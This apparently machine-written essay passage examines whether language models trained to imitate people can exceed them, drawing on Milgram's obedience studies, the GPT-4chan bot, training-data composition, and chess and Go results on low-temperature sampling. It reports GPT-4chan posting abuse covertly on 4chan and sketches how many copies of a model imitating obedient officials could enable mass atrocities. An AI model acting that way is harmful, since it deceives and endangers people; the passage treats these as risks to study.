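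The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) uses two imaginary worlds to illustrate why motives matter. In one, nearly every citizen has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Although the second world has fewer weapons and fewer people with access, which world is safer depends on what the people in each are like. To this focus on dangerous individuals, Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, adds Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which draws attention to those most responsible for creating catastrophic risks, such as powerful institutions. Most people who work in such institutions are ordinary.

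### Ordinary people in bad situations

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested how far ordinary people would go in obeying instructions to hurt someone. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he told 40 men that they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter instructed each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, adding 15 volts each time. The shocks were fake and the other man was an accomplice. Twenty-six of the 40 participants (65%) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts, although psychiatrists had predicted that only about one person in a thousand would.

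The rate varied with the situation. About 21% went to the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 10% did when two other apparent participants refused. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 93% went to the end. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found an overall rate of 44%.

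For ethical reasons, later researchers stopped at lower voltages. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped participants at 150 volts, the point at which the accomplice first demanded to be released. He found that 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. In Poland, Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a shorter series of ten switches, and 90% of the 80 participants pressed all ten.

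The main criticism is that participants may have seen through the deception. Only a little over half of Milgram's participants later said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in his records that those who believed it were more likely to refuse. Other psychologists think participants continued because they believed in the scientific project, not out of blind obedience to authority. These criticisms lower the estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger, but it stays well above one in a thousand, and the large differences between situations mostly remain.

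This complicates the example of ten malicious people in a million. There, the other 999,990 would never commit the harmful act, so a context could make it likely only by raising the probability the model assigned to imitating one of the ten. Milgram's results suggest that a context can also change what everybody else would do, so the typical human isn't a fixed limit either. In the mixture formula, the context can raise Pᵢ(a | c) for ordinary demonstrators without changing their weights. If 65% of ordinary people would go along with something, an accurate imitator of ordinary people should go along with it about 65% of the time.

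Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated Milgram's experiment with a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They described the experiment to the model one step at a time and let it write what each participant did. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end. Although the model may partly have been repeating what it had read about Milgram, and was only writing a story, it did not portray the average person as someone who refuses.

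### An imitator of an abusive message board

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a model to imitate some of the worst demonstrators he could find. He fine-tuned GPT-J, a free base model with six billion parameters, on about three and a half years of posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous discussion site. The board is notorious for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories. The dataset, which other researchers had collected to study online extremism, held 3.3 million threads and more than 134 million posts.

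Kilcher named the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the board without telling the users. The average behavior it had learned from was already abusive, and it wrote slurs, insults and conspiracy theories much as the users did. Kilcher called the model good "in a terrible sense", because it captured the board's mixture of offensiveness, nihilism and distrust. Harmless prompts could also bring this out. When Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, gave a public version some harmless text, it produced a racial slur. A sentence about climate change led to an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

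Nine copies of the bot posted about 15,000 times in one day, which Kilcher estimated was more than a tenth of all posts on the board. Each copy averaged more than one post a minute for the full 24 hours. Some users grew suspicious, partly because the first bot's posts showed the flag of the Seychelles and were sometimes empty. Others argued that the author was human.

Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled downloads after people had copied it more than a thousand times. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning the deployment. Kilcher answered that nobody had pointed to any actual harm. Nobody appears to have traced an attack or injury to the bots, and the board's users were already reading such posts every day. But such harm is hard to trace. In May 2022 a man who said he had formed his views on 4chan, largely on this board, murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in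 Buffalo, New York. No one could say which posts influenced him most, and the effect of 15,000 more posts on other readers would be just as hard to determine.

The episode also weakens Grilo's reply about cost. Kilcher didn't need the budget of a terrorist group or a company, because he started with a model someone else had trained and given away.

### One copy and many copies

A single copy of a malicious person, with only that person's abilities, is about as dangerous as the person. That can be very dangerous for people nearby, but societies have always had such people and survived them. Even the worst dictators and cult leaders did most of their killing through others. Stalin needed officials, guards and informers, and the leader of Aum Shinrikyo needed followers.

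A model can run as thousands of copies, which removes some of these limits. The difficulty of recruiting, which reassured Kallenborn and Ackerman, disappears if every copy receives the same context and imitates the same person. Copies of an obedient official could be as useful to a tyrant as copies of the tyrant. The fact that no human has ever taken over the world is weaker evidence in this case, because no human has ever been able to act as thousands of people at once. Each copy could behave like a human in every conversation while the copies together did something no human could do.

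Grilo answered such worries by saying that there would be many imitators and that they would keep each other in check. This is plausible if they imitate different people for different users, but much less so if one operator controls most of them or one flaw affects them all.

Extinction would still require much more. In the discussion with Miller, Grilo noted that even six billion deaths would be terrible but quite far from extinction, since about two billion people were alive in 1927. He was right, but this means a model could kill billions of people and still count as "existentially safe." Many copies of a model imitating the worst human behavior, with access to weapons or a state's institutions, could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of the twentieth century's worst atrocities without exceeding the disposition ceiling. Cohen and Hutter are probably right that an imitator limited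 to one person's abilities wouldn't end humanity, but mainly because, as Barnett argues, it would be too weak.

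## Whose writing a web-trained model learns from

A person's weight in the training data depends on how much of their writing it contains. About 1.2% of adults meet the clinical criteria for psychopathy, but their share of the text could be much larger or smaller, depending on how much they post and how much of it developers keep. Someone who never published anything has a weight P(i) of zero in the mixture formula, however typical she is.

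Suppose 1% of the million demonstrators in the earlier example write half the words. Each of these 10,000 people then has 50 times the weight they would have if everyone wrote the same amount, and 99 times the weight of each of the other 990,000. The effect on the harmful act depends on which group the ten malicious people are in.

| The ten malicious people | Combined weight | Harmful act in a neutral context | Harmful act in the 10,000-fold context |
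|---|---|---|---|
| Write as much as everyone else (equal shares) | 0.001% | 5 in a million | 4.5% |
| All belong to the quiet 99% | 0.0005% | 2.5 in a million | 2.4% |
| All belong to the prolific 1% | 0.05% | 250 in a million | 42% |

The maximum is still 50% in every row. Unequal amounts of writing change the model's default behavior and how far a prompt has to shift that behavior to reach the maximum.

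### How unequal the writing is

Real platforms resemble this example. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, studied 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% wrote half of the comments, while the least active half wrote 15%. The top 1% wrote 24% to 31% of the comments, depending on the subject.

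The people who wrote most were also more hostile. Kim and Noh used a classifier to identify hateful comments, meaning those that attacked a social group, in a sample of the comments. It marked 5.8% of comments by the least active 40% as hateful, compared with 15.2% of those by the most active 1%. Anger may lead people to comment both more often and more cruelly, though the data can't establish that.

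On Reddit, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and those accounts wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, according to figures that Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) cite in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. Their share is so large partly because an account with 5,000 comments has many more chances to post a toxic one than an account with five. The 3.1% figure also depends on a strict definition of toxicity. It rose to 33.1% when Lee and colleagues counted comments that only half of readers would find severely toxic. Kim and Noh's comparison is more informative because it measures the proportion of each group's comments that are hateful, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of comments.

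In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of inequality stayed fairly stable over time on X, YouTube and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Attention was more consistently concentrated than posting, at least within the five-day periods they examined.

### Who the writers are

Training data routinely includes Wikipedia. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports more than 600,000 active users, meaning account holders who made an edit in the past 30 days, 45% of whom work on the English edition. That edition contains over five billion words. About 80% of active editors are men. Bots were also writing for Wikipedia long before chatbots existed. Approved bots make nearly 40% of edits, and one wrote so many articles in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, that only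 the English edition has more.

Reddit users have influenced training data both by writing a great deal of text and by determining which other text is included. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were under 30, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 43% to 19%, according to figures in Gururangan, Card and colleagues' *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). In the marketing analysis *Reddit's Power Users Could Be a Great Audience For B2B Brands*, Amy He (2025) found that the site's frequent users in 2025 were still mostly male, and were richer and better educated than average.

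In an open replica of the GPT-2 dataset, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and *The Guardian* each accounted for 1.5%, so a few thousand journalists had much more influence on the dataset than most of the people who voted for their articles on Reddit.

English is the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), and no other language has much more than 6%. Fewer than one person in five speaks English. W3Techs counts sites rather than words, but Common Crawl, the public web archive many developers start from, says its data has always leaned toward English too.

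### Quality filters choose demonstrators

Developers don't train on everything in a web crawl, since much of it is spam, pornography or the same privacy policy repeated thousands of times. They run a *quality filter*, a program that scores each page and discards the low scorers. If the filter keeps a fraction kᵢ of demonstrator i's text, the new weight is

P′(i) = P(i) × kᵢ / Σⱼ P(j) × kⱼ

A filter that keeps 40% of a journalist's writing and 4% of a forum user's multiplies the journalist's weight relative to the forum user's by ten.

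OpenAI trained a simple classifier to filter web pages for GPT-3 by distinguishing three reference collections (Wikipedia, books and the pages popular on Reddit) from random web pages. The more a page resembled the reference text, the more likely the filter was to keep it. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because a school's ZIP code gives a fair idea of who lives nearby.

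Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values, for example, was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and all the demographic factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. The filter therefore favors people who write like reporters over people who write about their own lives.

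Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the quality filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news sources. The filter would therefore easily pass well-edited propaganda but might reject a clumsy, honest account of someone's week.

Later open datasets use different reference text. FineWeb-Edu (2024) used a language model to grade about 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those grades to score the rest. The main DataComp-LM dataset (2024) favors pages that resemble either instruction-and-answer data, much of it written by GPT-4, or popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Both choices give more weight to people who explain things, which probably makes the model's default behavior more helpful. Language models' output now also helps determine which humans a model learns from. Filters for harmful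 text change people's weights by the same formula.

### Whose opinions come out

In 2023 several groups compared models' opinions with those of real populations. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, in the whole country and in each of 60 demographic groups. On average, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

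The most extreme result came from a 2022 OpenAI model with further training on human feedback. Its answers implied an approval rating for President Biden of more than 99%, far above his rating with the public at any time. An ideal imitator would have reproduced the disagreement in its data. Reinforcement learning can push a model toward giving one answer almost every time, even when only a moderate majority of the demonstrators or raters favored it. The figure doesn't measure today's assistants, but training for high scores doesn't by itself restore the lost variety.

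Differences between countries are larger than differences between American parties. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT model questions from international surveys of values, along with tests of how people think. One kind of test asks which two of three things belong together, such as a train, a bus and tracks. Some people pair the train with the bus because both are vehicles, and others pair it with the tracks because it runs on them. The model most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more a population differed culturally from those societies, the less the model tended to resemble it (a correlation of −0.70, which is strong for this kind of research).

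Conditioning helps somewhat. When *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) asked a model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved toward that country's, but some reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably help. The mixture formula predicts roughly this if outsiders write most of the text about a country, because the prompt then raises the weight of people who write about the country.

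More representative data would not necessarily make models safer. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen on questions from the World Values Survey and checked the answers against human rights charters. The models with less Western values gave more culturally varied answers, but they were 2% to 4% more likely to conflict with human rights principles, particularly on gender and equality. The difference is small and most of these models are now old. Still, a perfectly representative sample of humanity would include many people who think a husband should control his wife, and anyone who promises a model with "human-like values" has to decide whether to include them.

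### Models with authors from before 1931

The best test of how much the authors matter would be to replace all of them and keep everything else the same. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came fairly close in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

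The two models describe the world very differently. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a time of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Their skills differ less. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the overall gap.

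Levine and colleagues also tested whether the old-text models could program. The people who wrote the training text had never seen a digital computer or Python, a programming language from 1991. Given a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share of the problems. All the correct solutions were either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far less than modern models can do, but no demonstrator had ever done it, so it would have been ruled out if the capability ceiling were a list of things people had already written.

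Some later text slipped into talkie's training data, so it can give a few facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Scanning errors are a bigger problem. In a controlled test, training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's weakness therefore comes from transcription errors rather than from the original writing. The chat version also had a modern influence. Levine and colleagues taught it to converse from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but they used Claude to judge its answers. After this training, an earlier version answered in listicles.

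Talkie doesn't represent the average person of 1930 either. The people who wrote its training data were mostly those whom a publisher, an editor or a patent office took seriously, and farm laborers and domestic servants wrote little of it. Talkie's creators warn that it can produce offensive text because it reflects the values of its sources. Many respectable writers of the period defended empire, segregation and forced sterilization, so the typical demonstrator in that data could be more objectionable to a modern reader than an unusual one in today's data. A disposition ceiling based on published people therefore changes as publishing standards change.

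### Machines among the authors

Newer web text has a different problem, because people didn't write all of it. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. It flagged 10% as substantially written or edited by machine. The detector makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can't explain most of the rise.

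Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third, though only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that these aren't a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite put the figure at around half for new articles and listicles, a share that has been steady since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite's number is probably higher because listicles are among the easiest things to automate. In early 2026, the share was 9% on .com pages and about 1% on .edu and .gov pages, so a filter that favors universities and governments also removes a good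 deal of machine text.

Suppose 35% of a new model's training text comes from one older model, and the same million people as before wrote the rest in equal shares. The ten malicious people now contribute 3.25 harmful acts per million opportunities instead of 5. But the older model is a single demonstrator with a weight of 0.35. If it would commit the act even once in 10,000 opportunities, it adds 35 per million, more than ten times what the ten malicious people contribute. In reality, several companies' models share that weight, but there are far fewer models than people on the web, and a flaw in one popular chatbot affects much more text than a flaw in one person.

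Dolezal and colleagues also found evidence that machine text makes online writing more positive and less varied in meaning. A more positive average may well be good for a model's default behavior, but it doesn't lower the ceiling, because the extremists' old posts are still there.

### What people never write down

Suppose 100 people read an insulting comment. Ninety-five close the page, four reply with insults and one replies politely. Only 4% of the readers were rude, but 80% of the replies were, and a model can learn only from the replies. People who hold back usually leave no text, so the data contains the formula's Pᵢ(a | c) only for people who decided to write something in context c, and they may be quite unlike the whole group that was in that situation.

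It is hard to get people who only read online discussions to join them. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a Reddit experiment that paid people $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. More people took part, but the most active users still dominated. Lisa Oswald, who led the study, warns that this imbalance gives readers a distorted idea of what the public thinks. A model trained on those comments is trained on the same distorted sample.

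Bad behavior goes unrecorded too. Most people who beat their children or cheat their customers don't post about it, and competent fraudsters have good reason to keep their methods secret. It's therefore unclear whether written text makes people look better or worse overall than they are, and the answer probably differs by subject.

The term "human-level" has a similar problem. Accountants write much of the text that resembles a careful answer to a tax question, so a model that matches the average writer of that text answers tax questions much better than the average person. But few skilled nurses have written down how they know that a patient is about to get worse, so a model that matches what they wrote would be a bad nurse. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* explains that when a model lacks information about a culture, it tends to fill the gap from the text that dominates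 its training. The same presumably happens with unwritten skills, and the gap is hard to notice because the result can still read as if an experienced person wrote it.

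## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Chess is a better test than tax answers of whether an imitator can beat its best demonstrator, because chess players are ranked and accountants are not. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on the games of weak players, and two of the models played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. They call this *transcendence*.

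### Three models and their teachers

The data came from about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. Lichess gives every player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating is about 1500, and a player rated 450 above an opponent should win roughly 93% of the game points between them. Each of the three models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, learned only from players rated up to the number in its name.

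Each ChessFormer is a small language model with 50 million parameters. It reads a game as a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Its input doesn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The transcripts include the final result, but training doesn't reward the model for winning.

To measure each model's strength, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a powerful chess program, at three of its weaker settings. They had first rated those settings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players, on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

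At a sampling temperature (a setting explained below) of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the first closer to 1450. ChessFormer 1500 did no better than the players it had learned from. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and the first two models outplayed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures.

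The researchers also took positions from 100 of ChessFormer 1000's games and used Stockfish to compare the moves the model chose at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |

An average gain of about two percentage points per move could raise the model's rating by hundreds of points because most of the gain came from a small number of positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. Weak players often play reasonably for a long time and then lose to one blunder, so a model that avoids a few blunders per game can improve greatly.

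### Sampling temperature as a vote

A language model writes by drawing each token at random from its probabilities, and the sampling temperature changes those probabilities just before the draw. A low temperature favors the likeliest tokens even more, while a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains. For a temperature T, the new probability of option a is

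P_T(a) = P(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b P(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the formula squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. As the temperature approaches 0, the model picks the most likely option every time. Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently in their proofs, but both definitions give the same result near 0.

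Suppose a position has one good move and 12 bad ones. Each of a thousand players has a 40% chance of finding the good move, and those who miss it choose among the bad moves at random, so each bad move gets 5%. An ideal imitator at temperature 1 also finds the good move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled so that they sum to 1. Squaring turns the good move's 0.4 into 0.16 and each bad move's 0.05 into 0.0025, or 0.03 for all 12. After rescaling, the good move's share is 0.16 / 0.19, or 84%.

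In a second crowd that differs only in its errors, 40% of players still find the good move, but 45% fall for the same trap and the other 15% are split among three bad moves.

| Temperature | Good move, scattered errors | Good move, shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 38% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Most players in both crowds choose a wrong move. In the first crowd, the good move is still the most popular one, so sampling at a low temperature tends to pick it, as a vote would. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, compare this to a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. In the second crowd, the most popular move is a trap. Lowering the temperature slightly helps a little because it removes the scattered errors, but a very low temperature leaves only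 the trap.

### When the vote beats every voter

The theorems in the chess paper assume an ideal learner with unlimited data, and demonstrators who all face the same positions and carry equal weight in each. Under these conditions, an imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best demonstrator, because its expected score is the average of theirs. The main theorem is that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always playing the demonstrators' most common move would outscore the best demonstrator.

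Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in two simple cases. In the first, a single player knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. The vote is then among that player's attempts, so one player is enough if the errors vary. In the second, each player is perfect in one part of the game and moves at random elsewhere. The random moves spread out evenly, so the expert's vote decides.

Real chess doesn't satisfy the assumptions, because nearly every position after about move 15 is new and there aren't many players' moves in it to compare. The model has to treat similar positions alike and, in effect, count the moves players chose in them as votes. The researchers found some support for this in the network's internal state, which reflected who was winning.

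They think ChessFormer 1500 failed because the players it learned from made less diverse moves. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Presumably the better players' errors come more from misunderstandings that many of them share. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how much moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the data for ChessFormer 1000 and least in the data for ChessFormer 1500.

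This fits the explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. All three also ended up near 1500, which might be the best a small network can play without seeing the board. Training the same network on masters' games would help tell these explanations apart. Maia is some evidence against a limit specific to ChessFormer. It is a different kind of network, and according to Zhang and Malach, its version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 also reaches about 1500.

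### The same effect in Go

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, ran a similar test in the board game Go. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the network they used learned to predict human moves from games by players of all ranks and many periods. The user tells it which rank to imitate. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. Hsueh and Ikeda had the network imitate three ranks and play 200 games at each against a program of about the same rank.

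| Rank | Wins when always playing the likeliest move | Wins when drawing moves at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28% |
| 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | 96% | 24.5% |

A perfect imitator should win about half its games at temperature 1. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that this model won fewer because it hadn't learned the probabilities perfectly, and because one terrible move can lose a game that was going well. They brought its win rate close to 50% by adjusting it to play nearer to the opponent's last move, as people tend to do, and lowering the temperature to between about 0.83 and 0.95.

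The 2 dan result suggests that a vote can still help when the players are fairly strong. The network beat only the rank it was supposed to imitate. Its training data included professionals, so the result doesn't show that it beat its best demonstrators.

An imitator can also play better than its demonstrators without any change in temperature, if its input leaves out something that made them play badly. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two chess imitators in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, and gave only one of them the clock time as input. They tested both at temperature 1 in positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left. The humans blundered on 11.6% of these moves, the model with the clock input on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The model without the clock input had learned a compromise between hurried and unhurried play,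 so it also played worse than the humans when they had plenty of time.

ChessFormer couldn't see a clock either, which may have helped it a little. But this can't be the main reason it beat the players it learned from, since its advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. The missing information matters more for the inequality in the mixture formula, which compares the imitator with people in the same context. If a forum doesn't record who was drunk, a model of its users will write insults slightly too rarely when imitating drunk users and too often when imitating sober ones.

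### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can beat everyone it learned from. The first, *skill denoising*, is the voting effect. In *skill selection*, the model relies on different people for different questions. In *skill generalization*, it combines facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

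They tested each of these on invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere. They trained language models on paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and believed false versions of others. In the denoising test, every expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but their errors were random. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, it was right about as often as one expert.

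Skill selection works even when most people share the same misconception, if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse, so each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an imitator at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time on both subjects. If each wrote half of the text on both subjects, the imitator would be right 60% of the time, and if they wrote mostly about each other's subjects, it would be right less than 60% of the time. In the simulation, a model trained on experts who knew as little as 1% of the facts was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

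That model could answer far more questions correctly than any one expert, but some expert already had each correct answer. Similarly, a chatbot that can discuss both contract law and kidney disease can answer more questions across all subjects than any individual, but may be no better than a specialist on any single subject. The learner built by Beliaev and colleagues beat its best demonstrator in much the same way.

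Skill generalization requires a model to combine what different experts know. For example, one expert might know which town a woman was born in, and another which country the town is in, while no expert knows which country she was born in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert could have known. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the separate facts in more ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right, although each step then required only one expert's knowledge.

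No individual had these answers, but a patient person with both experts' notes could have worked them out. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) goes further, arguing from small artificial tasks that a model can recover a rule that never appears in its data if the data contains enough of the rule's consequences. The paper suggests that a model could recover physical laws from experimental measurements in the same way, but for large language models this is still a prediction.

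Results from practical tasks are harder to classify. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) used several AI models to label aerial images of farmland for gullies, the channels that running water cuts into soil, and then combined their labels. The combined labels were slightly less accurate than the best single model's. But a new model trained on them beat every labeler by more than 5% in accuracy, so it had learned something from the images that combining the labels alone didn't provide. Because the labelers were AI models, this result is little evidence of whether a model can outperform the people it learns from.

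Some systems described as imitation learners improve mainly by trial and error. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports scores of about 9,000 to 12,000 on an Atari game in which the demonstrator scored about 1,900. The learner explored the game for itself, which a pure imitator can't do.

The chess experiment is therefore the clearest of these cases in which a model trained to imitate people beats all of them at a single skill. The result is modest, since a rating of 1500 is only average on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues write that it is no evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond a human expert. The model avoids mistakes that most of the players it learned from would also have avoided in the same position.

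### Applying the formula to conduct

The temperature formula also applies to a choice between a harmful act and a harmless one. Suppose an imitator gives the harmful act a 1% probability and the harmless one 99%. At a temperature of 0.5, which doubled the rate of good moves in the chess example, the probability of the harmful act falls to 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801), or about 0.01%.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of ten malicious people in a million, again with only two possible acts.

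| Context | Harmful act at 1.5 | Harmful act at 1 | Harmful act at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.03% | 0.0005% | 1 in 40 billion |
| 10,000 times likelier from a malicious author | 12% | 4.5% | 0.23% |
| 1,000,000 times likelier | 47% | 45% | 41% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the company with ten million neutral sessions a month would expect about one harmful act every 330 years instead of 50 a month. At 1.5, it would expect about 2,900 a month. But in the most pointed context, changing the temperature has little effect because the harmful act is already almost as likely as the alternative.

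A low temperature filters out less common choices, which removes blunders in chess but also removes refusals to do harm when most people go along with it. An accurate imitator of the participants in Milgram's original experiment, choosing once between continuing and refusing, would continue 65% of the time at temperature 1, 78% at 0.5, and every time near 0.

Low-temperature sampling also breaks the mixture formula's disposition ceiling. If everyone who might have written some context would commit a harmful act 60% of the time, the formula limits the imitator to 60%. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator would commit the act 69% of the time, and at temperatures near 0 it would almost always do so. A model can therefore exceed all its demonstrators in harmfulness for the same reason that ChessFormer exceeded all its teachers in chess. At any temperature, though, the probability remains zero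 for acts that no demonstrator would commit in that context.

Lowering the temperature can make a harmful reply more likely even when most replies are harmless. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 10% and 90 different harmless replies have 1% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the harmful reply's probability rises to 53%, because it was more likely than any single harmless reply. Something like this could happen if people tend to insult each other in the same few words but are polite in many different ones. Language models apply temperature to each token rather than to whole replies, so the effect depends partly on how early the wording of a harmful reply diverges from that of a harmless one.

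Shared faults are a problem for training as well as sampling. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarizes theoretical work finding that a model learning from a weaker teacher tends to keep the teacher's errors where the two represent a problem in the same way, and to reduce them elsewhere. If the same holds for conduct, common and easily learned prejudices would be among the last to disappear.

Developers can't run every model at a temperature near 0, because always choosing the most likely token often produces repetitive, low-quality text. A company can fix the temperature for its own chatbot, but someone who downloads the model can raise it, so a low temperature can improve a model's default behavior without narrowing the range of behavior it can produce.

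## Predicting text that many people wrote slowly

In a fast chess game, one person chooses each move in a few seconds. Much of the text that language models learn from took longer to produce and involved more people. Hundreds of editors may have revised an encyclopedia article, a paper's results section may report a year of laboratory work, and a short verse may have taken its author an hour. Nobody could produce any of these on the spot, but a base model has to predict them one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

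Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he uses texts like these to argue against the idea that a model, such as the GPTs behind ChatGPT, can't become smarter than the people it learned from. The idea is common. One commenter had heard it from skilled engineers at Google, and in AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, the writer admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

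### Harder to predict than to write

Training scores a base model by its *loss*, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 50%, 2 bits if 25%, and 0 bits if 100%. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens.

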